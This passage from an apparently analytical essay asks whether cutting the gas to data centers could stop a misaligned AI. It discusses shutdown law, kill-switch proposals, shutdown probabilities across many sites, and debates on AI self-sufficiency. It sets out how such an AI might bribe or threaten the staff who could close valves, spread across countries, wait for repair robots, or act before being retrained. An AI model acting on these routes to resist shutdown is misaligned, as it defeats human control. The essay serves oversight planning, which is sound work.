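None of these powers is specific to AI, but some could apply to harm an AI causes. If an AI broke into a pipeline's control system, the pipeline company could shut down to protect its own equipment, as Colonial's managers did. If an AI attacked the grid, the grid operator could use its ordinary emergency powers. The law is much less clear if an AI threatens people elsewhere, for example by attacking hospitals in another state, while its data center operates safely and the owner pays the bills.

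The last two powers in the table have the broadest wording. Many American building codes let a local official order a building's utilities disconnected to remove an immediate hazard. An official would normally take this to mean a hazard from the building, such as a fire or a gas leak, and might hesitate to apply it to software. Texas's disaster law covers harm from any human cause, including cybersecurity events. It lets the governor use private property to deal with a disaster. The governor could probably use this law to shut down a data center during a large AI-driven cyberattack, but the site's lawyers would have a good chance to contest this in court afterward.

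The companies involved in a site have the most freedom to shut it down. The AI company can switch off its own chips without proving anything, and the plant's owner can stop the generators, though it may owe its customer money. The law mostly limits outsiders, so it helps least in the case that most worries AI safety researchers, when the people in charge of the site are deceived or unwilling to shut it down.

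### Proposals to extend cut-off powers to private plants

Some people who work on AI safety want electricity regulation to fill this gap. *Ulrik Horn's Shortform* suggests that governments could require a "kill switch" for data centers to protect the grid, and that the military could have access to it. Horn sees an advantage in how little public attention electricity rules attract. This might make such a rule easier to pass, but fewer people would then check a power that a government could misuse. A switch on the grid connection also would not cut power to an islanded site.

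A wider proposal from 2026 would also cover private generation. Large AI sites would have to disclose their backup generators, fuel contracts and means of shutdown. In a declared emergency, a designated authority could order a specific site's power shut off if it had evidence that the site was contributing to an ongoing threat. Experts in AI or cybersecurity would judge the danger, and energy companies would only carry out the order. Sites would also need physical switches that worked even if their software was compromised.

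Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has set a precedent for treating computing differently from other uses of electricity. It can tell cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. But the miners accept this in their terms of service, and the purpose of the cuts is to save power for other customers. A 1 GW AI site could still run thousands of chips at 5%, so an order meant to contain an AI would have to cut all of the site's power.

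The simplest way to cut off gas to a site with its own turbines would be an order to close the valve where the lateral meets the site. The generators would stop within seconds, and neighbors would keep their gas because the lateral serves only that site. The order would also have to cover batteries, stored fuel and trucked gas.

A government could abuse this power by shutting down a company that had criticized it, or by threatening to do so to win favors. The disclosures could also reveal who uses which AI services. Critics who expect favoritism can point to Southaven, where federal lawyers took one AI company's side in court. Supporters answer that the law could set strict conditions, time limits and a review by a judge. But an AI may be able to copy itself elsewhere within minutes, so waiting for a judge's approval could take too long. A reasonable compromise would let the government shut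 down a site immediately for a day or two, but require a judge's approval to extend the shutdown. The government would probably also have to compensate the site for a mistaken shutdown, or officials would face heavy pressure never to use the power.

Cutting off the gas could also harm the data center's other users. The same campus might run a hospital's records or a bank's payments alongside an AI model, and a sudden loss of power would stop them all. This risk is small at a campus that only trains AI models. At a mixed site, the owner could put essential services on a separate circuit with its own backup power, but only if somebody required this before construction.

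Criminals or a hostile government could also use a remote switch to cause a blackout. An AI could send a false order, or a false cancellation, to a technician who has no way to check it. Requiring two people to confirm the order through a separate channel and then close a valve by hand would be slower but much harder to exploit.

States could introduce some of this without new emergency powers by attaching conditions to approvals they already control. New Mexico could make Project Jupiter's air permit or land lease depend on a tested manual shutdown, if its law allowed conditions unrelated to pollution or land. The bill that Trujillo described would suit such a rule better, although she does not mention an emergency shutdown in her account of it. Texas would need another method for pipelines whose routes don't require state approval. In either state, a company might start its turbines before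 getting approval, as xAI did.

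## Whether fuel dependence restrains a misaligned AI

Legal authority to cut off a site's gas has no effect until someone sees a reason to use it, and a misaligned AI might behave too well to give anyone a reason. Most writing about AI's dependence on people assumes a more extreme case, in which the AI has killed everyone and nobody is left to run the power stations.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide

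Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as every person on Earth dropping dead at once. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, pointed out in reply that both sides can lose a conflict, because an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would lose its own electricity.

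A misaligned AI would also run out of chips. AI Impacts puts the life of an AI chip at five to seven years. Making new ones requires a chain of specialized companies in several countries, with only a few companies at each step, and much of what their engineers know has never been written down.

AI Impacts considers four objections. One is that an AI might work out how to do all this by itself, but it couldn't be sure of succeeding without practice, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. Another is that robots could have hands as good as a person's, but that wouldn't remove the risk, because people still have to learn each trade.

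The AI might first practice making chips or maintaining its own grid, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice this much more easily than they would notice the AI lying about its goals. The AI might also force or persuade skilled workers to help, but it would need the cooperation of all the relevant workers, who live all over the world.

Lastly, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power or kill anyone. It concedes that some people kill others and then themselves, so this answer is incomplete.

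The essay was also posted on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). One reader there replied that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would have foreseen the problem and secured its independence beforehand. Another worried about a much weaker AI that causes a disaster without thinking it through, then calls for maintenance and gets no answer. Fuel dependence can therefore deter only an AI that plans well enough to see the danger but hasn't yet found a way around it.

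### How long the machines would outlast the workers

Critics think the power would last longer than the argument implies. In their view, solar panels would keep working unattended, and hydroelectric and nuclear plants could run for weeks or months. They add that an AI could switch off everything it didn't need, stockpile energy in advance or own its power plants. They doubt that an AI in a data center with its own nuclear plant would care about the rest of the grid.

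Nuclear plants are probably the weakest of these examples. A reactor shuts down automatically after many kinds of fault, including the loss of the grid it feeds, and operators have to restart it. The critics are right, though, that a private plant affects how long an AI would have power. Defenders of the argument have conceded that the power might last for months, but they expect an AI to need at least a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen capable robots to rebuild.

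Solar power is a bigger problem for the argument because it needs no fuel, and panels can last 30 years. One critic imagined a single chip running on a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots that collect more chips and panels and build more robots. A defender of the argument, who had expected the power to fail within two weeks, accepted that this AI could slowly rebuild because it didn't need the grid.

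Such an AI would start very small. A typical 400-watt solar panel produces about 80 watts on average over a year, so a chip that uses 2 kW, including its share of the cooling, needs about 25 panels, plus batteries for the night. Powering the 25,000 chips that a 50 MW gas plant could run would take about 625,000 panels. Gas is one way to power a very large computer, and an AI that could run on a small one might not need it.

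Another critic expects that an AI able to kill everyone would soon be able to maintain itself, because its software would keep improving. The critic argues that AI research would by then be moving faster than ever, so within weeks or months the AI could do the same work on far fewer chips and design the robots it lacked.

A site that cut its power from 1 GW to 50 MW would have a twentieth of its computing capacity, and its software would have to become 20 times as efficient to compensate, which takes a little over four doublings. If efficiency doubled every month, which would be extraordinarily fast, the AI would regain its old capacity in just over four months. A lightly loaded power plant might last that long.

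But better software can't change a filter or lift a turbine out of its casing. If there were no suitable robots near the site when the workers disappeared, even a cleverer AI would have no way to do the repairs. If there were a few hundred, better software might make them much more useful within days. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many robots there would be before the AI acted, and how good they would be.

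### How many people an AI would need

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) counts robots, power plants and chip factories as part of self-sufficient AI, because the systems must be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human has died. She uses power plants to show why capability alone isn't enough. An AI might be able to direct all the repair work, but if humans were still carrying it out when they died, the AI might struggle to build and deploy robots quickly enough to save the grid. Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

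Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. The two debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026).

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does, so better AI could put thousands of existing machines to use. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind, especially the hands. He also worries about upkeep, because a robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is a poor replacement for a worker. Sidewalk delivery robots already seemed to work well when he first wrote about them six years earlier, but they still aren't widespread.

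They also disagree about how many people an AI would need if it directed their work. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces who did whatever the AI told them. Lee thought an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra said she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still thought the number was too low because the remaining manual work is scattered around the world, and an AI that needed ore from a mine in Chile, for example, would need someone at that mine.

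Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She thinks that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough for an AI to take over.

Gas supply needs far fewer people than that. Based on the earlier averages, supplying a 1 GW site takes about 510 people, or about 120 without those who drill and service wells. But the whole pipeline needs maintenance even if the site uses only a fifth of its gas, so the true minimum for one site is probably a few hundred people with the right skills. They would also need food, trucks and spare parts from others.

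An AI with a few hundred capable helpers might therefore keep one site powered long before it could replace its chips. Losing power would also threaten it sooner, since a gas plant could fail within weeks, while chips last for years. The AI would need fuel to survive its first few months, but to last much longer than its chips it would need the tens of millions of people behind the rest of the economy.

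### Which restraints would still hold

Whether fuel dependence gives people any control depends on what they know and whether they are still there. The table shows how much control each kind of human involvement provides at a site with its own gas turbines.

| Situation | Permission | Interruption | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody suspects the AI | Limits new plants and pipelines | Possible, but nobody has a reason to do it | Workers do it for as long as the site pays |
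| People know and try to stop the gas | Blocks expansion, but is too slow to stop a running site | Works within seconds at the site, or days if it has stored fuel | Refusing to work takes days to months to have an effect |
| The workers are gone | None | Only automatic shutdowns | Full power for days or weeks, and low power perhaps for many months |

### When nobody suspects the AI

If a misaligned AI arouses no suspicion, its owner orders and pays for gas under an ordinary contract, and people at half a dozen companies do the work of supplying it. The AI doesn't have to coerce or persuade these people, although AI Impacts imagines it having to enslave or perfectly persuade every skilled worker it needs.

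The gas is also cheap compared with what the site earns. At $3 per million Btu, a 1 GW site spends about $650,000 a day on gas and, by Thomas's estimate, takes in about $30 million a day in revenue. If the price rose tenfold, gas would still cost less than a quarter of the revenue. As long as the AI remains useful to its owner, the owner has a strong financial reason to keep the turbines running.

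The need for permits still limits how quickly the AI's computing power can grow, as at Project Jupiter. But officials judge power plants and pipelines by their effects on land, air and water, so they would delay a misaligned AI no more than a harmless one.

Suppliers will almost certainly notice that they are supplying an AI data center. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Stargate Abilene needs a few thousand construction workers and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. But suppliers can't see what the AI is doing. A gas meter records only how much fuel the site burns, and a site needn't burn more fuel to run a model with hidden goals than to run one without them.

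Researchers who test the model, or staff who monitor its behavior, could discover that it is misaligned and warn the gas company, so the company wouldn't have to detect the problem itself. This could work only if someone has arranged it beforehand. A control room that gets a call from a stranger about a dangerous AI will probably do nothing, and with good reason, because acting on every such call would let any prankster cut off a customer. The gas company would need to know whose warnings to trust and how to check that they were genuine. The usefulness of cutting off the gas therefore depends on how well people can detect misalignment, and control over the gas supply doesn't help them do that.

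Dependence on gas still gives an undetected AI a strong reason to avoid causing a pandemic, a war or a financial collapse. Any of these could cut off its power, because it needs the gas workers alive, healthy and at work, along with the economy that feeds and equips them.

An AI's dependence on gas workers protects people's lives better than it protects their control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for essential physical work. Kings relied on farmers for all their food without having to obey them. An AI that gradually gained influence over companies and governments could leave every gas worker in place, and the gas would keep flowing for years.

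### When people know and try to stop the gas

Cutting off the gas supply matters most once people recognize that the AI is dangerous. If a site has no stored fuel, closing its gas inlet valve shuts it down within seconds, but someone has to be willing to close the valve.

An AI might try to persuade, pay or threaten the people who could stop it. This is difficult at any one site, because a single person can close a valve and the AI has to prevent everyone from acting. If the AI runs at many sites, the advantage shifts to it, because the people trying to stop it have to succeed at all of them.

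Suppose that the AI runs at 20 sites, that ten people at each could cut the power, and that each of them has a 30% chance of acting on a warning. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one person acts at a given site is about 97%. The chance that this happens at all 20 sites is:

(1 − 0.7¹⁰)²⁰ ≈ 56%

If each person had a 50% chance of acting, the chance of stopping all 20 sites would be 98%. If only three people at each site could cut the power and each had a 30% chance of acting, the chance would be about 1 in 5,000. Automation that reduces the number of people who can reach a valve could therefore make an AI much harder to stop, even if the valve works as well as before.

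A two-person rule would protect a site against false orders, but it would also make stopping every site less likely. In the same calculation, requiring two of the ten people at each site to agree lowers the chance of stopping all 20 sites from 56% to about 4%. The rule needs people who have trained for the situation and have already agreed on what would justify a shutdown, so that each of them is far more likely than 30% to act.

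Real decisions wouldn't be independent. Ten employees of one company hear the same news and answer to the same managers, so they might all act or all refuse. A colleague could also reopen a valve that somebody had closed without authority. This makes managers especially important, as they were at Colonial, and an obvious target for persuasion.

Payment is probably a greater risk than open threats. A plant manager who doubts the warning may put off a shutdown until morning just to avoid losing a customer worth $30 million a day. Advance agreements could reduce this pressure by protecting staff from dismissal and companies from lawsuits if a good-faith shutdown proved to be a mistake.

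The AI may also be running in several countries. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* acknowledges that people's ability to switch off servers would make a takeover harder, but predicts that a large population of AIs would find several places safe from shutdown, with help from human allies. American officials cannot order gas valves closed abroad, and many data centers elsewhere run on grid power that depends little on gas.

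One reply is that a shutdown can be worthwhile without stopping every site. If people stopped 19 of 20 equal sites, the AI would lose 95% of its computing power, and everyone would know where the last site was. Other governments would also have reasons to fear a misaligned AI. This reply is good as long as those governments believe the warning that the AI is misaligned. A government that thought the AI was helping it against a rival might keep its sites running, and the remaining 5% of computing power could be enough for the AI to recover.

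The people in charge could usually cut off the site's gas by closing its lateral, the branch pipe that connects it to the main pipeline. Even if the AI's allies controlled the site, a crew could close the lateral where it leaves the main pipeline, miles away. Closing the main pipeline would also cut off homes and hospitals, which gives the people in charge a strong reason to hesitate. In winter, it could kill more people than they believed the AI was about to. Harm to homes would be hard to avoid only if the lateral had other customers, or if the AI had taken over the main pipeline's control system and managers had to shut down the pipeline to regain control.

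The need for permission and upkeep would restrain a misaligned AI less than the need for fuel. Workers' refusal to maintain the site would matter most in a long standoff, when people outside couldn't reach the site and nobody inside could repair it. But the site would probably run out of fuel within a few months, even with full tanks and most of its chips switched off.

### If the workers are gone

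If everyone died, nobody could refuse a permit or close a valve. Automatic shutdowns would still interrupt the gas supply, and no one would be there to restart it.

Upkeep would matter most. The AI seems to have little time under the earlier estimates, which are about six days at full flow for the pipeline and two and a half weeks at full power for the turbines.

But the pipeline estimate assumes that the pipe has to carry its normal flow. Without people, most other customers would soon stop using gas, because factories would stand idle and furnaces with electric fans would stop when the grid failed. With less gas moving through the pipe, there would be much less friction.

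Take the earlier pipeline, in which the pressure falls from 1,000 to 750 psi over 70 miles. If it normally carries 1,000 MMcf/d and now supplies only one 1 GW site, its flow falls to 210 MMcf/d, and friction falls to about 4% of what it was. Gas that entered at 1,000 psi could then travel 500 miles without any compressors and still arrive at:

√(1,000² − 0.21² × (1,000² − 750²) × 500 ÷ 70) ≈ 930 psi

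A site near a large storage field might have gas for much longer than six days. At the start of winter, the storage fields together hold enough to run a single 1 GW site for about 50 years. Most of that gas would be out of reach, because a site can draw only on fields that connect to its pipeline, and the pressure in those fields falls as they empty. The supply would also end if a single valve between the field and the site closed automatically.

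The generators would then probably fail before the gas ran out. If the site in the earlier example cut its load to 5%, it would need only one of its fourteen turbines at a time. If it started a new one whenever the last one failed, and each ran for the 1,000 hours assumed earlier, the fourteen would last 14,000 hours, or about 19 months. This is close to a best case, because idle turbines deteriorate and the shared cooling, controls and fuel filters could fail much sooner. The estimate suggests that the critics are right to speak of months, at least for a site that can cut its load this far.

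How the AI could use those months depends on what people had built before they died. If the only robots nearby were delivery carts, it would probably wear out its turbines one by one and then shut down. If companies had already put repair robots into power plants and compressor stations, it might keep a few turbines running indefinitely and use them to rebuild the rest. AI Impacts's point about untested skills applies here because the AI would have to get many difficult repairs right with no expert to ask. But it could survive some failed repairs if it had spare machines to practice on.

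An AI that planned carefully would see that it might fail, and would have little reason to accept that risk if it could wait.

### An AI that waits until robots can do the work

AI Impacts expects people to notice if an AI practices running its own supply chain. This is much less reassuring if companies are already using the AI for that work, because its growing independence would look like ordinary business to an outsider. An AI wouldn't have to build repair robots in secret, for example, if pipeline companies bought them to save money and used AI to control them. Cotra expects companies throughout the AI industry to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

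Gas supply suggests a slower process. Pipeline companies automated most of their compressor stations long ago, yet the total hours their staff work have risen since 2021. This is closer to Lee's expectation that specialized machines will do 95–99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as repairing the machines when they break. He would take rapid growth in humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, because they could take over the last few percent. The past few years of pipeline work aren't conclusive, though, because the robots Cotra has in mind weren't available.

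People may not notice when AI stops depending on them for fuel. A later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, uses the word "adequacy" for the first point at which machines in an industry can produce anything at all without people. At that point, output would still fall disastrously if the people left, but not to zero. According to the essay, this point is hard to observe in AI research because nobody would hand the work over to machines that were only barely capable of it. It is also hard to observe in a gas pipeline, because no company would send its staff home for a year to test whether the pipeline could run without them.

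A less drastic measure would be for regulators to collect pipeline and power companies' records of how often someone has to visit each station or turbine, and why. Regulators could then see whether machines were going longer between visits and which repairs still needed a person. Cotra wants a similar map of the whole AI supply chain, with an estimate of how many people could disappear without affecting the AI. Gas would be one of the easier parts to map because it involves relatively few machines in known places.

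Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developers may retrain it, replace it or discover its goals in the meantime. If there were a 30% chance of this each year, the AI would have only a 17% chance of lasting five years undisturbed. It might then prefer to act early, even if it thought it would probably fail. Fuel dependence gives an AI more reason to wait but can't guarantee that it will, and better detection could push it toward a desperate attempt.

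An early takeover attempt would be dangerous but easier to defeat, because gas workers would still be running the supply and could shut it off. A patient AI would give people years to find the problem, if they were looking for it. Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned AI would eventually become self-sufficient and watching for steps in that direction. In gas supply, such a step might be a proposal to remove the last manual valve at a site, or to let the AI that uses the power also control the plant that generates it.

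Even if robots did all the upkeep on a gas pipeline, people could still interrupt the supply with a hand-operated valve, provided that they could reach it and the robots couldn't reopen it. Companies have a commercial reason to automate repairs, but they would save very little money by doing without the manual valve.
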